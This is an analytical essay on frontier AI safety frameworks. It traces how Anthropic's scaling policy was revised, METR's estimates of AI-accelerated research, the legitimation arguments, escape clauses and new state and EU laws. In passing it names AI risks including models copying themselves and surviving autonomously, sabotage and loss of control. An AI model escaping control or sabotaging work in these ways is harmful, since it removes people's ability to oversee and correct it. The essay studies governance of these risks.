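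Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's new policy makes honesty easier. If the old requirements had stayed in force, he would have expected the people writing each Risk Report to face constant pressure to argue either that Anthropic's models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the required standard. Now they only have to describe the risk.

Critics can reply that this fixes the incentive by removing the rule. If a speed camera never leads to a fine, drivers have no reason to cover their number plates, but they also have less reason to slow down. Williams and Freund make the related point that a Risk Report which concludes that the risk is unacceptably high, but still defends deployment, won't cause the same reaction as a pause. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

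Which side is right depends largely on what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. If it was never going to pause, the old commitment distorted its measurements and did little to restrain it. If there was a real chance that it would pause, the public has lost some protection in exchange for better information. Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would stop for long because of a voluntary policy. But he helped decide that Anthropic shouldn't have to, so his prediction isn't independent evidence.

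The new policy also leaves some of the incentive in place. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, it must publish more about its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. It avoids this work if it finds that the risk is low. Crossing the threshold for automated research brings other duties, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and searching them for security threats. It could also lead to a delay if Anthropic had clear evidence that it was ahead of every competitor. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. This would weaken the incentive, because Anthropic would take on less each time it declared that a threshold had been crossed.

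The early Risk Reports suggest that removing the automatic pause didn't solve the problem by itself. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first report, from February 2026, didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. The claim may still have been true, but METR's criticism casts some doubt on whether the format makes candour easier, as it was supposed to.

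The August report was a closer case, because Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two that defines its threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

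Anthropic's public statement was literally correct, since 1.97 is less than two. Anthropic may have left out the details for commercial or security reasons, and not to avoid declaring the threshold, but a reader who saw only "less than a factor of 2" still couldn't have known that the private figures came within 2 percent of the limit.

### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. It could do so in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate and find it plausible that automating research accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

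Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress at double the rate means a gain of about 81 in one year, not 18. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Someone has to estimate both baselines, and a modest change in either could determine whether progress counts as doubled.

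For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied internal data over about eleven weeks and METR also interviewed employees, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's central estimate was a doubling, but its uncertainty range ran from about 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so an honest analyst could put the true figure on either side of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted material.

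Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks in the filings for its initial public offering. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, it said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's statement was about a single model, while the determination was based on the company's expected progress.

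This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared a threshold that he says would previously have required it to pause or slow down, and it did so when the consequences were much milder. But the declaration appeared in a share prospectus, and a company that hides an important risk from investors can face lawsuits. Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, so it had a strong reason to disclose the risk whatever its safety policy required, and securities law may have influenced the declaration as much as the new policy did.

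It makes sense to let a company act on expectations because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. A developer that waits for a clear trend may respond too late. A warning based on a forecast can leave time to improve the safeguards.

But expectations are much harder to check. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen relevant forecasts but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them. As Zinner points out, outsiders can therefore read the conclusion but can't examine the forecast behind it. Later data won't settle what Anthropic expected either, because it may have sincerely expected a doubling even if progress turns out slower than forecast.

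This is a minor problem when a company declares a threshold crossed, because few people will accuse it of being too cautious, but it is more serious when a company doesn't declare one. A developer that wants to avoid the consequences can say that it doesn't expect a doubling, and no measurement of its current models could prove that it does expect one. Publishing dated, numerical forecasts would make this harder, because outsiders could compare them with later results, as the economists compared the German banks' estimates with the loans that went bad.

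## Does a written permission make risk-taking respectable?

A written rule could increase risk even at a company that measures its models honestly, by making risk-taking look respectable. This legitimation argument depends on two causal steps. Publishing the permission has to weaken the moral, reputational or political pressure against taking a risk, and that has to lead the developer to take more of it. If only the first step happens, the rule improves the company's image without changing the risk.

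Trammell's model doesn't include resistance of this kind, but adding it gives an idea of how much it could matter. Suppose that S = 4 and k = 1, and that angry staff, bad publicity and political trouble take away half of what the developer would gain from each unit of capability. The developer then maximizes e^(−C/4)(C/2 + 1), so it chooses C = 2, and the survival probability is 0.61. If a published rule makes the resistance disappear, the developer goes back to C = 3, and survival falls to 0.47. If the rule instead gives critics better arguments, and resistance takes away two thirds of the gain, the developer chooses C = 1, and survival rises to 0.78.

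A rule could make some people more willing to take risks and others less so. Inside a company, people hesitate mostly for moral reasons. A manager who feels uneasy about a release can tell herself that the filter passed its test and that the company settled the question a year ago. Karnofsky has described the opposite effect at Anthropic. After the company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, people discussing whether to change the classifiers or exempt a customer from them often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thought this discouraged changes that added risk.

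Most people can't judge a model themselves, so they may rely on the fact that it passed. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used the framework to defend itself, but the Midas Project had also based its complaint on it.

A dozen published policies may give regulators a reason to delay legislation. Anthropic introduces its policy partly as a way to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs, an assurance that busy legislators would welcome. Legislators may also copy company rules into law, but that is a separate effect, since a law can bind companies that never wanted a rule.

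### Pollution up to the limit

The sociologist Ulrich Beck made an early version of this argument in *Risk Society* (1992), about official limits on pollutants in air, water and food. A limit forbids emissions above a certain level but also authorizes emissions up to it. Beck thought that society then treats the permitted amount as harmless, however harmful it really is, and that anyone who limits pollution has also agreed to some of it. He accepted that limits may prevent the worst outcomes.

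In his opening chapter, Beck (1986) describes the underlying problem as keeping hazards within what people find "tolerable" without holding back modernization. AI developers write their frameworks to solve much the same problem.

Whether a limit adds to pollution depends on how much the polluter was emitting before. Suppose the limit is 50 units. A factory that was emitting 80 has to cut back. A factory that was emitting only 20, because its neighbours kept complaining, can now go up to 50 and tell them that it is within the law. The legitimation argument is about the second factory, so it applies to AI only if developers would otherwise take less risk than their rules allow.

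Beck also objected that officials set limits for one substance at a time, while people absorb many substances together. In 2023, Simeon Campos, who posts on a forum as simeon_c, similarly complained that responsible scaling policies didn't seem to cover dangers that arise when several capabilities interact. A model could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous, and a reader who saw only passes would probably not suspect it.

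### Torture warrants

The closest parallel to the dispute over AI rules is a debate about torture. After the September 11 attacks, the lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued in the Los Angeles Times (2001) that American authorities would certainly torture a captive who knew where a bomb was about to explode. He therefore wanted the law to require a judge to approve each case by issuing a "torture warrant". The alternative, he thought, was to condemn torture in public while quietly approving of it.

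Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, traced the idea of torture warrants to a visit to Israel in the late 1980s. The security services there used rough interrogation widely, and people justified it to him by citing the rare case of the ticking bomb. He asked why they didn't limit it to that case and require a warrant. He opposed torture and expected warrants to reduce it, since a requirement for prior review "simply imposes an additional level" of scrutiny. As evidence, he pointed out that the Kennedy administration tapped Martin Luther King's phones without a warrant in the early 1960s, on grounds too flimsy for any modern judge to accept.

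Dershowitz admitted that torture warrants had the serious drawback of "legitimating a horrible practice that we all want to see ended or minimized". His critics thought this was decisive. The judge Richard Posner, whom Dershowitz quotes, expected officials to explore the outer bounds of any rule that permitted torture: "Having been regularized, the practice will become regular." Posner preferred to keep the formal ban and not enforce it in extreme circumstances.

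Dershowitz also quotes a warning by Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented when the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Jackson argued that a military order usually lasts no longer than the emergency, but a court decision approving it creates a principle that lies about "like a loaded weapon". Dershowitz replies that the decision has since become infamous, partly because the court approved the policy openly. He thinks letting the order stand without review would have set a more dangerous precedent.

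In *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz* (2004), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry explains how permission might do harm. She imagines an interrogator who is sure that his prisoner knows where the bomb is. If torture is a crime, he has to ask himself whether he is sure enough to go to prison for it, and he may discover that he isn't. A warrant removes this test, and Scarry argues that it also tends to prevent later review, as search warrants have historically protected officials accused of trespass.

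The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents refused one of roughly 25,000 requests over twenty-five years. This could mean that the court approves almost everything or that officials bring it only strong cases. Dershowitz gives an example of officials holding back a request. Before the September 11 attacks, government lawyers didn't seek a warrant for Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious student pilot, because they expected a judge to refuse. A count of how many AI releases a company's rule had stopped would be ambiguous in the same way.

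Other critics rejected the proposal's premises. *The Torturer's Apprentice*, in The Nation, argued that Dershowitz had made torture look respectable. Rejali's *Tortured Truth* (2002) disputed that torture could ever be safe, legal and professionally administered. If Rejali is right, a warrant would permit torture under conditions that could not be met in practice. A deployment rule would have the same defect if it named safeguards that nobody could make work.

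Dershowitz's best evidence comes from Israel, where a government commission addressed the interrogation methods in 1987 and the Supreme Court outlawed many of them in 1999. Dershowitz believes the court could confront the issue only because the commission had brought it into the open. That may be true, but the ruling came twelve years after the report, and the commission had offered interrogators a legal defence in the meantime. Openness may therefore have made the practice respectable at first and helped to end it only later, and a twelve-year delay would be very long in AI development.

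The comparison with AI is imperfect, and some differences favour each side. A torture warrant would have weakened an existing legal ban, but releasing a powerful AI model is generally legal, so a voluntary rule has much less of a prohibition to weaken. However, Dershowitz wanted a neutral judge to give permission, whereas an AI company usually writes the conditions itself and decides whether it has met them. Scarry's test applies well to AI, because an executive with no rule to point to might ask whether she would stake her own career on a model's safety, and a published rule permitting release makes it easier to avoid that question.

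### False reassurance about AI

Campos criticized responsible scaling policies for giving policymakers this kind of comfort. He predicted that companies would promote weak policies and that politicians would struggle to tell them from strict ones, because the difference lay in details nobody had quantified. He also expected politicians to like the policies, which seemed to remove the need to choose between capabilities and safety.

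One of Campos's examples was Anthropic's first policy, which said that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world by itself. He pointed out that it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten or one in a thousand. When he asked some forecasters and safety researchers how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, he got estimates above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. He suggested "catastrophic scaling" as a more accurate name if developers couldn't rule out a 1 percent risk.

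These estimates came from an informal poll of people he knew, so they are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Experience since then is little help in checking them, because even if the true figure were 5 percent a year, the world would have had about a 93 percent chance of getting through the eighteen months after Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections. The estimates do support the narrower point that some informed people put the risk higher than a reader would have guessed from the word "responsible".

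Campos proposed that every such policy begin by admitting that the company can't show its measures are sufficient, and point to another document listing measures that would be. If false reassurance is the problem, this is an easy remedy. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly does this by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Christiano accepted part of the criticism. He agreed it would be bad if the name created a false sense of security, and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 percent risk of extinction responsible. But he thought a very good policy, carried out effectively, might cut the risk tenfold, and he expected such policies to legitimize precaution. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made regulation harder, and that where he had advocated them, the likely alternative was less action. He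 and Campos therefore disagreed mainly about what would have happened without the policies.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a more specific accusation in comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalled many conversations with people who thought it essential to beat China to powerful AI. When he objected that China would steal the model's weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. Habryka had long considered the commitment unachievable. Without it, he believes, more people would have realized that only drastic measures could keep the weights safe from a determined state, and some would have changed their plans.

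If Habryka is right, a restriction acted as permission years before anyone had to comply with it. Anthropic had promised to put the protections in place before going further, and people took this as evidence that the protections would exist, which made racing look more sensible. But the evidence for this account is one person's memory of private conversations. Another commenter, who had discussed this level of security with many people in AI safety and policy, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy, but thought it plausible that the policy had contributed. Habryka replied that he meant other people, such as leaders of the effective altruism movement and safety researchers, including some at AI companies.

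He also argued that the policies had used up effort that could have gone into persuading governments to regulate AI directly and slow it down. He estimated that around 60 percent of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved towards plans built on evaluations and if-then commitments. If so, this would make risk-taking politically easier by occupying the people most likely to object to it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less appetite for slowing AI immediately, and Beth Barnes of METR said the organization had taken few experienced people away from other technical safety work. Nobody has measured the 60 percent, and some of these people would have worked on evaluations anyway.

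A simpler reply to all these critics is that companies were already deploying models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, months before Anthropic published the first safety framework. Companies evidently didn't need a written permission to release those models. This is good evidence about 2023, when few people were trying to stop them, but weaker evidence about much more dangerous models, which may meet more resistance.

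### Fixing the visible problems

The computer scientist Wei Dai (2025) gives a version of the argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that doesn't require anyone to be complacent or dishonest. Wei Dai divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and policymakers can easily understand, and illegible ones, which they can't. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a model while they can see an unsolved legible problem, but an illegible one won't stop them. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk.

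Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of helping someone cause a disaster with a biological weapon and a separate 3 percent chance of causing one by sabotage. Its developer knows about the first risk, but nobody there has considered the second. Then a better filter cuts the first risk to 1 percent. If that risk was keeping the model off the market, the company now releases it, and the public's risk rises from zero to about 4 percent. If the company was going to release the model anyway, the filter cuts the public's risk from about 7 percent to about 4 percent.

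Several commenters doubted that visible problems delay deployment. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai answered a similar objection by restating the argument to cover only problems likely to delay deployment. This is a fair fix, but it makes the argument much narrower and leaves open how many such problems there are.

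Another objection is that work on visible problems can help solve hidden ones. Wei Dai attributes a similar reply to Christiano, who defended training models on human feedback partly because it builds knowledge and skills that harder problems will require. Researchers can also test their ideas better on problems they can observe.

An explicit deployment rule strengthens Wei Dai's argument in one respect, because it makes certain problems official conditions for release. Once the company has solved those, the burden of proof falls on anyone worried about something else. But listing a problem also makes it visible to executives, which Wei Dai considers almost as good as solving it. Adding conditions to the rule as researchers find new dangers would follow Wei Dai's recommendation.

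Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) suggests, following a discussion with another forum user, that decision-makers should realize there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, so it is very risky to base deployment decisions only on the visible ones. An executive who believed this could still use a rule to rule out some deployments, but she would never treat it as permission to deploy.

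### Day-care fines, biased advice and good deeds

Psychologists and economists have tested some of the mechanisms that legitimation would need. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals there increased and settled at about twice their earlier level, with no such rise at the other four centres. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high.

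The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a fine, they saw lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and they inferred from the small fine that they faced nothing worse. Either way, a formal rule weakened an informal restraint, and removing the rule didn't restore it.

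The study shows that this can happen, but a fine is a poor match for a deployment rule. Paying 10 shekels didn't get the teacher home any earlier, whereas a good filter reduces the harm from a model. A rule that lets a company go ahead as long as it publishes an explanation is more like the fine. If the explanation takes little effort, executives may come to see it as enough to justify a risky release. The parents also knew the teacher they kept waiting, and it isn't clear how much guilt was restraining companies in the first place.

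In the second experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of disclosing advisers' incentives (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005). Students guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance, using advice from other students who had examined the jars more closely. Advisers who were paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guessers weren't told about this incentive and about $24 if they were. The guessers who were told discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

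Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead people who had been warned. The second possibility is the worrying one for AI, because a company that has published a frank account of a model's dangers may feel that it has done its duty and that anyone who uses the model has accepted the risk. However, many of the people at risk will never have read the report or used the model.

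The advisers in this experiment also couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. An AI developer usually has a similar choice, since it can add safeguards before it publishes its risk report. Disclosure seems most likely to backfire when a company can't reduce the risk it is disclosing, or has already decided not to.

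The third line of research concerns moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. In a 2009 study, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using positive, negative or neutral words, then gave them a chance to donate to charity. Donations averaged $1.07 after positive words, $2.71 after neutral ones and $5.30 after negative ones. By analogy, managers who have just published a demanding safety policy might feel entitled to a riskier release.

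This finding has not held up well. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce results from the same paper, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time. A year later, Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed those studies in 2019 to correct for journals' preference for positive results. The effect fell to 0.18 with one method and to about zero with another.

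A later analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found a much larger effect when other people had observed the good deed. If that holds up, it matters here because companies publish their safety policies. But these studies mostly measure small choices one person makes within an hour, whereas a release involves many people over several months, including some whose job is to object. Moral licensing is therefore the weakest of the three supports for the argument.

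### Telling legitimation from description

A published rule may only describe what a company already planned to do. If the managers of the imaginary chatbot company had privately settled on their 99 percent standard before publishing it, the rule would appear to have permitted the release, but the company would have released the model on the same day without the rule.

Comparing the same company with and without a rule would help show whether critics or supporters are right. Publishing the rule should change nothing if it is only a description, but if it legitimizes risk, the company should drop precautions that the rule doesn't require, as the factory emitting 20 units moved up to 50. The comparison would have to hold constant the model's danger, the quality of the safeguards and the pressure from rivals. Economists came close to this with the German banks because the banks adopted the new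 rules at different times. AI developers also adopted their frameworks at different times, but there are only about a dozen such developers, and their models were changing quickly.

The first step of the argument is easier to test. Researchers could describe a release to a large sample of people, giving everyone the same model and test results, and tell only half of them that the company had published its condition for release a year earlier. If that half found the release more acceptable, the rule would have made it more respectable. The test results have to be identical because learning that a safeguard works is a good reason to relax, and the effect would count as legitimation only if people relaxed more than the evidence justified. Such a survey couldn't show whether companies take more risk as a result.

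Anthropic's revision of February 2026 offers a rough test of whether one company's rules can make risk-taking respectable at others. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta softened the labels in its framework two months later, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether it was following Anthropic's example. The evidence would be much stronger if Meta's managers said they had previously felt unable to make the change.

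The most convincing evidence would probably come from a company's internal records. They might show that managers planned to hold a model back because of a danger the rule didn't mention, then released it after someone pointed out that it met every published condition. The danger and the safeguards would be the same, and only the appeal to the rule would have changed the decision. Records of a manager abandoning a planned release because she couldn't defend it under the rule would be equally good evidence for Christiano's side. Companies rarely publish such records, but a court could order their disclosure.

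## Do written rules harden into official policy?

Companies rarely publish their internal deliberations, but they do publish each new version of their rules, so outsiders can track how the rules change. Both permissions and restrictions can harden into official policy. Opponents of explicit rules fear that a company's early guess about what is safe enough will remain in force after better evidence appears. Supporters hope that written restrictions will keep a company from dropping a precaution once it gets expensive.

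Permissions may last longer than restrictions. A restriction puts the company at a disadvantage for as long as it holds a model back, whereas nobody at the company has much to gain from repealing a permission.

Trammell's model can be used to estimate roughly when a developer would abandon a restriction. As before, k = 1 and the developer has promised to stay at C = 1 until safety work reaches S = 4. Suppose it can rewrite the promise at any time, but the resulting loss of trust reduces its payoff by a tenth. At S = 3, rewriting would lower its payoff from 1.43 to 1.39, so it keeps the promise. From about S = 3.3, rewriting would raise its payoff, so it moves from C = 1 to C = 2.3, and the chance of survival falls from 0.74 to 0.50. If the loss of trust reduced its payoff by a fifth instead, it would keep the promise until S = 4. The wording is the same in both cases, so how long a restriction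 lasts depends on how much the developer loses by changing it.

### What the new laws copy

A law could give developers more reason to follow their written rules. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and protects its models' weights. It must then follow that framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

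California's law makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework, but not much harder to change it. Legislators left companies to choose the thresholds and safeguards, so a company could comply with a weak framework as long as it covered the required topics. A company can also weaken a strong framework, though it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

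New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act, which, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act was due to take effect in January 2027. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also contained a ban on unreasonably risky models. Both states enacted a duty to publish a framework without the ban.

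The European Union's rules are more demanding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that level.

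That is a restriction, and one reader asked Karnofsky how it differed from the kind of regulation he said nobody had come close to passing. The main difference is that the developer proposes its own definition of "acceptable", though European regulators can disagree with it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, and it can demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but Meta must still meet the AI Act's own requirements.

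All three sets of rules take the format of the company frameworks, with thresholds, safeguards and someone responsible for applying them, but none copies a particular company's threshold or list of safeguards. Spreading the format was one of Anthropic's goals for its policy, and the company counts it as a success. The fear that one firm's early estimate of tolerable risk would become everyone's legal standard hasn't come true so far.

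Companies have also kept their voluntary promises somewhat separate from their legal ones. Anthropic covers its statutory duties in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. The separation is partly practical, since each law has its own definitions. But it also lets a company make its boldest promises in a document that may not be legally binding and write the binding one more cautiously, which it has reason to do when a law punishes companies for breaking their own rules.

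A permission could still become a legal standard without any new statute. In American negligence cases, courts often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care. If a dozen developers release models behind similar filters, a company sued over an attack will point out that it did the same. This defence doesn't always work. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court said a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

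### A floor for regulation

Karnofsky had hoped that company practice would become the minimum for regulation. Politicians could build on the voluntary rules if they turned out to care a lot about the risks from AI, and if they cared little, those rules might be the best protection available.

By February 2026, he thought this had only partly worked. The most promising laws required companies to have something like a responsible scaling policy, but he didn't think any had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. He had noticed that policymakers cared enormously about whether a safety practice was feasible without slowing the industry down, so it was much easier to require practices that developers already followed than ones none of them had adopted.

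If Karnofsky is right, companies must already follow a restriction routinely before it can become law. The promise to pause was a poor candidate because no company had ever had to keep it. Filters against biological weapons are a better one, since several companies already run them. Karnofsky now puts more of his hope in getting companies to adopt many precautions that don't slow them down, which legislators could then require one by one. This is a sensible plan for those precautions, but it does little for the ones that do slow companies down, which competitive pressure is most likely to eliminate.

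### Escape clauses and the worst rival

Anthropic's restrictions were never quite as firm as they looked because each version of its policy before 2026 contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace how this clause broadened. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic also promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

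In April 2025, OpenAI added its own provision, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The provision is stricter than Anthropic's clause in one way, because it applies only after the other developer has released a system.

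These conditions make it harder for a company to lower its standards secretly, but they may not stop it from lowering them gradually. When every company reasons about marginal risk, the least careful one has a large influence on everyone's standards. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99 in 100 dangerous requests and a careless rival's stops 60. OpenAI could weaken its filter to stop only 80 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then go down to 70. Both could truthfully say that they were safer than the worst developer and that the dangerous capability was already available.

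Anthropic changed the rule without ever using its clause. It wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, had "not yet arisen".

### Three years of revisions

By July 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy eight times. The table sorts the main changes by whether they required more or less of the company.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
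|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for speeding up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing methods; a model's ability to copy itself and survive alone no longer triggers stronger safeguards; wider escape clause |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
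| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models; public safety goals; effort to match rivals' better safeguards at similar cost | Implied pause dropped; security against states becomes a recommendation for the industry; lower threshold for automated research removed; nuclear and radiological risks removed |
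| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Research threshold refers to doubled AI progress, not doubled productivity of researchers |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear (new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons) |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Must disclose each redaction in a Risk Report | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; research threshold narrowed again |

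Some of these placements are debatable. Anthropic describes the 3.1 change as a clarification, and the longer testing interval may have produced better tests. Even so, most of the tightening concerns what the company must write down, show to someone or submit for review, while most of the loosening concerns what it must do before it can go ahead.

Version 2.2 was a small change that took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that jailbreaks were a likelier route to that than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company wasn't about to need the exemption.

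Version 3.4 made the research threshold harder to reach. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without help from AI, and that this help kept it at the old pace. AI would then have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because the threshold was meant to detect research that keeps accelerating, and here progress might only continue at the same speed. The change didn't let Anthropic avoid the threshold, which the company declared met four months later.

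The safeguards Anthropic had already built fared better than the ones it had only promised. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 didn't lower any existing protection. Anthropic still commits to filters at least as robust as the ones it introduced for ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. This restriction did harden into policy, although the eleven-month gap in the classifiers shows that a company can keep a commitment on paper while part of the safeguard is missing.

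The same protections, ASL-3, are also the best example of a permission hardening. Anthropic first judged them sufficient for models that could help people with basic technical training. Under the current policy, they are also the minimum it promises for models that could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists and so help a well-funded team develop a new weapon. At that further threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole meet a higher standard, one that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Its own commitment is to protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request, though it may well do more.

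Anthropic isn't alone in revising its rules. Meta softened its labels in April 2026, and OpenAI decided in August to rewrite its framework.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence in February 2026.

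Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The public cares about the total risk from all developers, but each company controls only its own share. If careful developers pause development to build safeguards while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. On this view, a company's promise to keep its own risk acceptable regardless of what others do could make the world more dangerous.

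That argument alone doesn't explain why Anthropic had to rewrite the policy, because the escape clause already covered careless rivals. Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement. It had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that this would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered the grey zone that Karnofsky describes, and even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Meanwhile, the American government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth.

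The safeguards for the highest levels also looked out of reach. The research organisation RAND describes its security standard for stopping the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its own top levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because looser definitions would have kept the promise in place but made it worthless, and far fewer people would have noticed.

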